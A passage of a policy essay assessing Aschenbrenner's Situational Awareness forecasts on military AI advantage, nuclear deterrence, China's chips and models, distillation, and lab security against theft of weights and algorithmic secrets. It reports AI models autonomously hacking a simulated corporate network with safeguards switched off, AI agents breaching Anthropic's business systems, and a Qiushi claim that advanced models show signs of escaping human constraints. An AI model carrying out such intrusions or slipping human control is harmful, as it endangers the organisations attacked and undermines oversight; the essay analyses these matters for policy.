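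But the robot factories would come too late to decide a war within a lead of one to three years. Aschenbrenner says economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy is about 14 times as large after a decade, enough to overwhelm a rival that had stood still, but only 1.7 times as large after two years. He allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to "trounce" the others, and by then a rival two years behind would have had superintelligence for eight years. The leader could convert existing factories to making weapons, as the United States did when it raised aircraft production from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, but a rival could do the same. To decide a war within the lead, robot factories would have to double in number every few months.

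The atomic bomb is a useful precedent. For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with the most powerful weapon yet invented, but Stalin still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The Americans had only about 50 bombs at the time. They didn't have enough of them, or enough willingness to use them, to dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

### Hacking

Software is the main exception to these delays because an attacker can copy it instantly, without a factory. It is also the part of Aschenbrenner's argument that now has some direct evidence.

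The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test how well AI models can hack. A US security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Nobody planted a way in. The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no passwords for it, and had to take administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

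*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models developed new techniques and built their own tools. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, then the best model AISI had tested, took over a small, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

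The conditions favored the attackers in several ways, which Zorz lists:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the models from hacking.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onward.
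- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them.

The network was also small, with no real users or old equipment. Real organizations tend to have more forgotten weak points, which probably makes an attack easier, but they also tend to have more to search through, which probably makes it harder.

This result should worry every military, since all of them run logistics, personnel records and planning at least partly on ordinary office networks. It is much weaker evidence that AI could shut a military down. Taking over one Windows network over most of a day, while nobody fights back, is a different task from disabling hundreds of dissimilar systems at once and keeping them down while troops move. Radars, missiles and submarines run on specialized hardware, and armed forces isolate many of their most important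 networks from the internet. Isolation doesn't guarantee security, but an attacker often has to get someone or something inside first.

AI models also do worse on harder targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware and none of the "Elite" ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that in the attacks Britain's cyber agency has seen so far, criminals and others have used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. The agency found no new kinds of weakness in those attacks.

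The closest thing to a wartime test predates all of these models. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military relied on. The Ukrainians switched to other equipment and kept fighting. A cyberattack on a military gains the attacker some hours or days, and the attacker must have forces ready to use that time.

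Aschenbrenner is writing about AI that hacks much better than the models of 2026, and the improvement since April makes his expectation more plausible than it was in 2024. Defenders will have better AI too, but they may be slower to use it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that a senior official at the UK agency thinks attackers can currently use AI more freely. So a lead of months might well allow a damaging surprise attack. The test gives no evidence on whether the damage would last long enough to decide a war.

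### Disarming a nuclear power

Unlike Iraq, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and a country that expects nuclear retaliation has good reason not to attack, even if it has better drones. Aschenbrenner's boldest claim is that superintelligence would remove this obstacle too. He argues that the country leading in AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, or even deactivate them remotely, without suffering serious losses itself.

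Strategists call an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons a counterforce strike, and the victim's ability to retaliate afterward its second-strike capability. To prevent retaliation, the attacker has to destroy almost all of the weapons. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 95% it falls to 0.6%, and on average five launchers survive, each with one or more warheads that can destroy a city. In practice the outcomes would not be independent. A hidden flaw shared by all the launchers could let the attacker disable every one, while a wrong assumption in the attacker's plan could spare dozens, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack beforehand.

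In a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They also discussed the question on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They agree with Aschenbrenner about the stakes. In a passage quoted by their interviewer, Rodriguez, they say that if AI did undermine deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled" in its ability to threaten and dominate others. But they doubt this will happen soon, because the physical obstacles are so large. The difficulty varies with the kind of weapon.

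**Submarines.** Light and most radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest ones. AI should be good at picking a faint engine noise out of a noisy recording, but a sensor has to be close enough to record it. The attacker also needs to know where every submarine is at the same moment. A submarine last heard 24 hours ago and moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles. Swarms of underwater drones could perhaps follow each submarine from port, but the leader would have to build them in large numbers and get them past the rival's patrols. China's submarines are an easier target than America's because only a handful carry ballistic missiles and those are relatively loud.

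**Mobile launchers** are trucks that carry nuclear missiles and hide in tunnels, in forests and under netting. AI could help more in finding these, because satellites and drones already collect more images than people can look through. But in the Gulf War, coalition aircraft with complete control of the air searched open desert for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a survey commissioned by the US Air Force found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one. Some of the targets that pilots hit were decoys. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the hiding side as much as the searching side, because it can also design better deceptions.

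**Missile defense.** Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. But more than half of these were slow drones, and Israel and its allies had ample warning. That October, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and dozens got through. Intercontinental missiles are even harder to stop, because their warheads arrive much faster and can travel among decoys in space. Defense against nuclear weapons also has to be nearly perfect. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and if it launched all of them, a 99% success rate would let six through. Robot factories might eventually build thousands of interceptors for each missile, as Aschenbrenner suggests, but the rival would probably notice. In the meantime, it could build more missiles or other ways of delivering a bomb.

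Some serious scholars have made arguments that support Aschenbrenner's claim. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that the United States might already be able to destroy Russia's whole long-range nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack, and warned that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. They have since renewed the warning, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make such an attack feasible. But events after 2006 also illustrate the difficulty with Aschenbrenner's claim. Russia replaced many of its old missiles with new ones on mobile launchers, and no American president acted on the calculation.

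Nobody can rule out that superintelligence would find a method that today's strategists have not thought of, and Aschenbrenner relies on this possibility when he mentions "completely new scientific and technological paradigms". But he calls a disarming advantage "likely" and supports that claim with little more than a list of things that might be invented. If he is wrong, a country with a two-year lead could probably win a conventional war at lower cost and spy on its rivals at will, but it could not invade a nuclear power without risking its own cities.

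The belief that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be dangerous even if it is wrong. In a 2018 RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040, and that its effect depends as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. A government that expects to lose its deterrent may build more missiles or keep them ready to launch within minutes, even if its submarines are as safe as before.

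## Whether China can catch up and is trying to

In the China essay of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected China to become a formidable rival once the Communist Party understood what AGI would mean. He thought China had a clear path: "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Chinese AI looked weak when he wrote, and he ranked the best Chinese models with those of second-tier American labs. He pointed out that one of the best Chinese models, Yi-34B, had nearly the same design as a model Meta had released for anyone to use.

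Aschenbrenner thought the Americans' better methods might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, enough to keep them comfortably ahead if China didn't steal those methods. If it did, the contest would depend on who could build more chips, power plants and data centers.

### Chips

Manufacturers grade their chipmaking processes in nanometers. A smaller number generally means more transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit on a chip. China's best manufacturer, SMIC, had reached 7 nanometers by 2024. To go much further, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

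Aschenbrenner argued that 7 nanometers was good enough, since Nvidia had used such a process for the A100, its leading AI chip of 2020. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC made, performed about as well as the A100 and cost about $17,000. Nvidia's newer H100 did roughly three times as much work for $20,000 to $25,000, so China was getting a third to half as much computing per dollar.

Aschenbrenner thought China could afford higher chip manufacturing costs. By his figures, manufacturing a chip with its memory and packaging costs less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for it, and chips make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center. Manufacturing is therefore about a tenth of a data center's cost, and tripling it would raise the total by about a fifth. He was less sure that China could make enough chips. Nobody outside China knew how many working chips SMIC could make, and Huawei still relied on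 foreign high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors. The United States restricted exports of that memory in December 2024.

Both the quantity and the performance of China's AI chips have turned out to be serious problems. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip for the year has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, released in 2022. In total, Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

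Huawei plans to use bigger chips, simpler arithmetic and larger systems to narrow the gap. It intends to connect 8,192 chips into one machine. Nvidia puts 72 in a rack, where every chip can reach every other at full speed. Huawei cannot match that speed between distant chips in a machine with thousands of them. It also hopes to stack layers of circuits from 2030, but Nvidia will probably do so two years earlier. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030 and doubt China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

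### Electricity and data centers

Aschenbrenner was right about electricity. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese industry, reports in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 and the United States about 200. Much of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce well under a third of their rated power. But even a fifth of what China has added would be four times the 100 gigawatts that Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster needs. Yew and Wen (2026) think the buildout could help China narrow the gap in AI (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*).

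So far it has not, because a lab can't use electricity without chips. Aschenbrenner predicted that power and construction, rather than chips, would limit the largest clusters. Some Chinese writers agree that this is now true of the industry as a whole. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, writes that the hard limit on AI has moved from a shortage of chips to a shortage of power. Within China, however, chips are still the limit.

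Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. The site is probably one of the largest in China, with about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. The true figure could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice that. Even so, on their figures, all 1.5 million chips that Huawei had sold from its two main Ascend models by March 2026 would at best roughly match Colossus 2.

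China's total computing power is higher than this because its companies also use foreign chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calculate that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

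Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. These rentals will give them the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post. One million H100s provide about as much computing power as Huawei's entire chip output for 2026.

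China's access to smuggled chips and overseas rentals may not last. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Washington and the American labs moved against both in November 2026. China's computing power therefore depends heavily on how well the United States enforces its export controls. Although Aschenbrenner called the controls "incredibly prescient", he expected China to get around them by making its own chips in bulk. By late 2026, it was getting around them mostly with Nvidia chips instead.

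### How close Chinese models are

The leading Chinese labs publish the weights of their best models, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a fair measure of how far China is behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

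The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Moonshot had already put the model online on October 23. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher at the time on another index from the same testing company, by 58 to 55. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

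The gap in hacking is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored about as well on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

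The hacking gap is the most relevant to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive, but a model half a year behind can still do damage. In an Epoch AI experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

Scores on single tests are less reliable. Zhou reports that GLM-5.3 ranked first in the world on one test of finding software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A lab can do well on one test by concentrating on that kind of task, and Barry's index suggests the model's broader hacking ability is well behind.

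All these comparisons leave out models that labs haven't released. Raschka notes that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This may be partly why Wang gives a larger gap of six to nine months, although he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. In a race to superintelligence, the private models would matter most, because a lab would use its best system for AI research before selling it.

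China is still closer to the US than its supply of chips would suggest. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a country with a seventh of the computing power should be about ten months behind if its methods are equally good. If American methods were also worth a tenfold larger cluster, as he expected, the lag would be almost two years. This is only a rough check, because neither side puts all its chips into a single model, but it suggests that American labs do not have the large advantage in algorithms that Aschenbrenner thought they would keep unless it was stolen. Chinese researchers have either developed comparable methods themselves or obtained them from someone else.

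### Distillation

American officials have offered distillation, which requires no break-ins, as an explanation for China's progress. A developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. If the answers include steps of reasoning, the second model can also learn how to approach similar problems. The developer still needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from, but avoids much of the expensive trial and error.

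On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

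The two sides disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since American officials want support for tighter restrictions and Chinese companies want credit for their engineering.

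The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Moonshot did more than copy the latest American model. Moonshot put it online less than two months after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the closed model that K3.1 Pro matched. Moonshot must have built most of the system before it could query Fable 5.1, although it may have distilled earlier models. Distillation can keep a developer close behind the leader, but nobody outside a lab can query its models before release, so a developer who wants to overtake must find other ways to improve.

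Better evidence may come soon. American labs moved to block distillation in November, and Parekh thinks the American lead, which was three to six months, is growing to nine. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the official explanation will look stronger, but access to chips also tightened in November and could explain some of the gap.

Distillation works through the products labs sell, so The Project would not stop it by moving researchers to a guarded site. The government would have to restrict who may use the models or keep the best ones off the market.

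### What Chinese leaders want

Aschenbrenner predicts the Communist Party will eventually make an all-out effort to build AGI. He admits the Party might be incompetent, or might stifle AI for fear of losing power, but he "wouldn't count on" either. He expected Chinese leaders to take notice when AI began to automate software engineering and its revenue exploded. Both have now happened, so if he is right, there should be some sign of the effort by late 2026.

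Analysts who expect a race can point to official plans. In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to use the "new whole-of-nation system" for AI, the Party's term for concentrating the state's resources on a technical goal. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that China has the engineers, the energy and, for now, the chips to be a serious competitor. It adds that American data centers depend on Chinese-made parts, many of which China could tamper with. These capabilities make China dangerous even if its models are behind, but they don't show what its leaders have decided to do.

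The companies' aims are clearer than the government's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company was pursuing AGI and that its problem was access to chips, not money. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would be a step toward automating AI research. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the general approach "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, which would help explain why they worry less about losing control.

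Many China specialists think the government has different priorities. Its main recent AI policy, the "AI+" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025, promotes the use of AI in factories, services and government offices. It targets over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. Xi told officials to focus on applications in the same speech in which he invoked the whole-of-nation system.

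The government also wants to control what AI does at home. Since 2023 companies have had to submit chatbots for a security review before offering them to the public, and the chatbots' answers must reflect "core socialist values". In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment say the government tightens such controls when it feels technologically strong and loosens them when it feels behind or the economy is weak. A race to AGI plays little part in their account. Wang adds that Chinese AI executives remember what happened to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, when the state cracked down on the technology industry in 2020.

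*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes China's strategy as "fast follow". According to the essay, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it accepts weaker models, tries to keep the lag to one or two years by smuggling chips and stealing technology, and relies on being better at applying AI. Under this strategy China treats the United States as a rival, but the plan makes sense only if being a year behind isn't disastrous. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a year or two decides wars, the plan is a blunder, and he would expect Chinese leaders to correct it once they understood this.

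If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely, China's plan to spread AI is sensible, but it may not succeed. In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than its research output would suggest.

China may also not face a sharp choice between applications and AGI. Wang reports that some Chinese researchers think combining AI with robotics is a better route to general intelligence than building ever larger language models. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University, in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), describe an effort in that city to reach AGI partly by embedding AI in industry and daily life. If they are right, some of China's industrial policy also serves the pursuit of AGI, though by a slower route than an American lab would choose.

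Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and that Americans who act as if it were could start such a race. Richard Hanania had raised a similar worry in the title of his reply to Aschenbrenner, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. One of its members said that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that he found no evidence for this in the commission's report.

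The Chinese government's actions on chips are better evidence than its plans. Beijing pushes its labs to use domestic chips that are years behind, and when Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China, Chinese officials discouraged companies from importing it. A state that wanted to win a race ending in 2027 or 2028 would buy every good chip it could. Beijing's approach makes sense if it expects a long contest and does not want to depend on a supplier that the United States can cut off.

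An all-out effort would need enormous data centers. Cottier and Bye searched satellite images of China's main hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The search does not rule out a secret program, which could spread its chips over many ordinary buildings or rent them abroad. But a program as large as the one Aschenbrenner expects would be difficult to hide.

### The Qiushi essay

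In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an unusually direct warning about AI. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

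The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Most of the passage around it concerns faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan also complains that "certain countries" treat everything about AI as a security matter, impose export controls and exclude developing nations from making the rules. Qing Yuan calls for international cooperation but not slower development. A follow-up on Qiushi's website, *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable System of Global AI Governance* (2026), urged governments to set firm safety limits, keep AI under human control, leave industry room to experiment, and start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

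Qing Yuan's essay is evidence that part of the Chinese establishment has "woken up" to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is central to Aschenbrenner's forecast. But the essay presents it as a common danger, not as the prize Aschenbrenner predicted China would see. Public essays on global governance are partly diplomacy, however, and no one would reveal a secret weapons program in one. A government can also fear losing control of AI and still want to build it first, as some people in American labs do. jacquesthibs notes that some readers take the essay as the journal's own opinion, not as a change of policy.

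### Why ability and intent can differ

The evidence from 2026 suggests that China could compete but is not trying to. It has ample electricity, thousands of good engineers and labs within months of the frontier, but its government has not organized them into a single effort to build superintelligence.

Military planners usually give more weight to ability than to intent, because a government can change its aims in one meeting while its rival needs years to respond. That argument is reasonable here, and stronger than it looks from national totals of computing power. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China but five labs share it equally, each lab has less than twice what China would have if it pooled everything. Parrack treats such pooling as a serious objection to relying on the American advantage. China's government could order it without a breakthrough in chips,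 but doing so would take chips away from the factories and services that the AI+ plan is meant to help.

But if planners assume the worst about China's intent, they can end up racing against an effort that doesn't exist, which could lead the United States to take unnecessary risks with safety. Underestimating China, on the other hand, could let it catch up unnoticed.

Whether China can catch up also depends on when superintelligence arrives. Wang used to think that China was better placed to win in the long run. He changed his mind over the past year because the gap in computing power keeps widening, and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to become competitive. China cannot outbuild the United States by 2028, when Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence, but by the late 2030s it may well have the chips to go with its electricity. Aschenbrenner's short forecast therefore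 weakens his argument that China could outbuild the United States, and leaves China almost entirely dependent on the other route he describes, stealing from American labs.

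## Protecting AI models and methods from theft

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that American spending on chips and researchers will achieve nothing if China can steal the results. He thinks this danger alone makes a government project necessary.

Spies could steal the weights of a finished model or the algorithmic secrets behind it, and a lab has to protect the two in different ways.

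### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but the file's large size makes it easier to guard. RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that frontier models take up terabytes. If a lab limits its servers to sending out one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy a terabyte, and the lab has that long to notice. Most employees can work with the model through software that never reveals the weights, so the lab can keep the file on a few isolated machines.

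An algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code. Gladstone AI, a consultancy on AI and national security, interviewed current and former lab researchers for *America's Superintelligence Project*. The researchers generally believed that a single idea could let a rival train models ten times as efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Researchers also record such ideas in code, messages and slides, and remember them when they change jobs.

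Aschenbrenner still thinks labs can keep these secrets. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He also points to trading firms such as Jane Street, which protect methods that an employee could give away in an hour. The comparison is a little generous, because trading firms often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, until what they know is out of date. California, where most frontier labs are, does not enforce agreements that keep people from joining a competitor.

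Stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, since a rival needs its own chips and engineers to turn methods into a model (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). Aschenbrenner still wants labs to protect methods first, because researchers are inventing the methods for AGI years before anyone trains it.

However, he most fears the theft of model weights. If China stole a model that could do AI research just before the intelligence explosion, he writes, it could start its own, and "any lead the US had would vanish". That is an overstatement if the United States keeps its advantage in chips. With a seventh of the computing power, China could run only about a seventh as many copies of the stolen model, though its best model would immediately be as good as America's.

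### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, for its 2024 framework. The framework defines five security levels by the type of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
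| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Disloyal employees have far less money and skill than a criminal gang, but RAND puts them at the same level because they already have access. The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year, so a frontier lab should expect to be a target. These powers reserve level 5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND cautiously defines the top security level as one that could "plausibly" be claimed to stop most level 5 attacks.

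AI has probably made these figures out of date. RAND measured attacks by how much time human specialists would need, but AI models can now do some of that work cheaply, as AISI's test showed. As these models spread, small groups will be able to mount attacks that once took a large team, and labs will need better defenses against every kind of attacker.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic secrets with the help of 20 experts. They identified 44 ways an outsider could obtain a secret. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or party and those recruited by foreign intelligence services. They thought even amateurs could exploit several of the weaknesses, which come from careless habits at the lab.

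The main remedy is to divide research into compartments so that no single employee knows everything. The burden on the lab rises steeply with each level:

- Levels 1 and 2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice and cost little.
- Level 3 adds formal classification of documents, monitoring for disloyal employees and a ban on personal devices for research.
- Level 4 adds shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel and a review of what employees publish.
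- At level 5, people with security clearances work only at isolated sites and may have to live there. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab could probably reach level 3 and still look like an ordinary company, but might need the government's help at levels 4 and 5. They do not conclude that the government would have to own or direct the lab, and they leave open whether any particular secret is worth the effort of protecting it. Some of their experts with a background in commercial cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most of those with a background in intelligence thought them essential for defending against a state.

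### How well the labs are protected

In 2024, Google DeepMind placed itself at the lowest of the five levels in its own safety framework, although Aschenbrenner thought it might have the best security of any lab. Labs had made some progress a year later, when Thiergart (2025) estimated in the conference talk *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. A few had started on parts of level 4, and some were far behind. She based this on her own dealings with the labs, which do not publish their levels. Thiergart co-leads an industry task force that wants American labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028.

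That same month, Anthropic announced that it had adopted a stricter standard, ASL-3. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most attempts to steal model weights, but says the standard does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, which are the threat Aschenbrenner has in mind.

In April 2025, Gladstone AI reached a much harsher judgment, concluding that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. It had interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces veterans. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told it that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on all of its work. A former OpenAI researcher described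 two weaknesses that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable weights. He said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Gladstone quoted its sources anonymously, blacked out many passages and published no technical evidence of a theft. People who worry about security are also more likely to talk to investigators who share that worry. Gladstone writes that "we should assume" China knows all the algorithmic secrets, but admits that it has no specific information about which Chinese companies received them. The OpenAI researcher's account deserves more weight because it is specific and firsthand, but it shows only that a theft was possible.

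Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 are better documented. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had used Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. One member of the chat worked for a contractor and had access through that job. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Using a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but the incident suggests that labs also have to worry about their suppliers' security.

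In October, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, the agents got in through another company's software. They reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages.

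Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said nobody had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access that day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's program for outside researchers. Cathedral replied that it had followed security research standards. Each side has an interest in its version, since Cathedral is a security business and Anthropic has to keep its customers' trust.

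If Anthropic's account is right, it had kept its weights separate from its office systems. The intrusion is more worrying for algorithmic secrets, because researchers discuss their work in messages and meetings. It is unclear whether Cathedral could have read any of these discussions. The hacker who got into OpenAI in 2023 also reached internal messages.

### Whether state help requires state control

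Aschenbrenner's main evidence that security requires a government project is the opinion of one unnamed expert, who thought China could probably steal the weights even after a private lab's crash security program. The expert said that only "more or less, a government project" could reduce the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner does not explain how the expert reached this estimate, and "more or less" could describe many arrangements.

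He also lists government security resources that companies lack: the authority to vet employees intensively, the threat of prison for leaks, guards for data centers, and the expertise of agencies such as the NSA, which conducts electronic spying and defends against it. But the government already provides versions of all these to private industry. It vets defense contractors' employees for security clearances, and the NSA advises the contractors. Under a 1996 law, anyone who steals trade secrets for a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. Private nuclear power plants have armed guards, and a federal regulator tests them with mock attacks. Labs may need stricter versions of these measures, but none requires the government to decide what a lab trains.

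Gladstone wants the government to secure the existing labs even if there is never a national project. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists it asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day.

The measures that would leave labs in private hands differ in cost and in what they protect. Sharing intelligence is the cheapest. In 2025, Gladstone found that labs received no regular warnings about foreign spying. It recommended that the government provide them and that the NSA test the labs' defenses. But a warning only helps if managers act on it, and the OpenAI researcher's story suggests that they may not.

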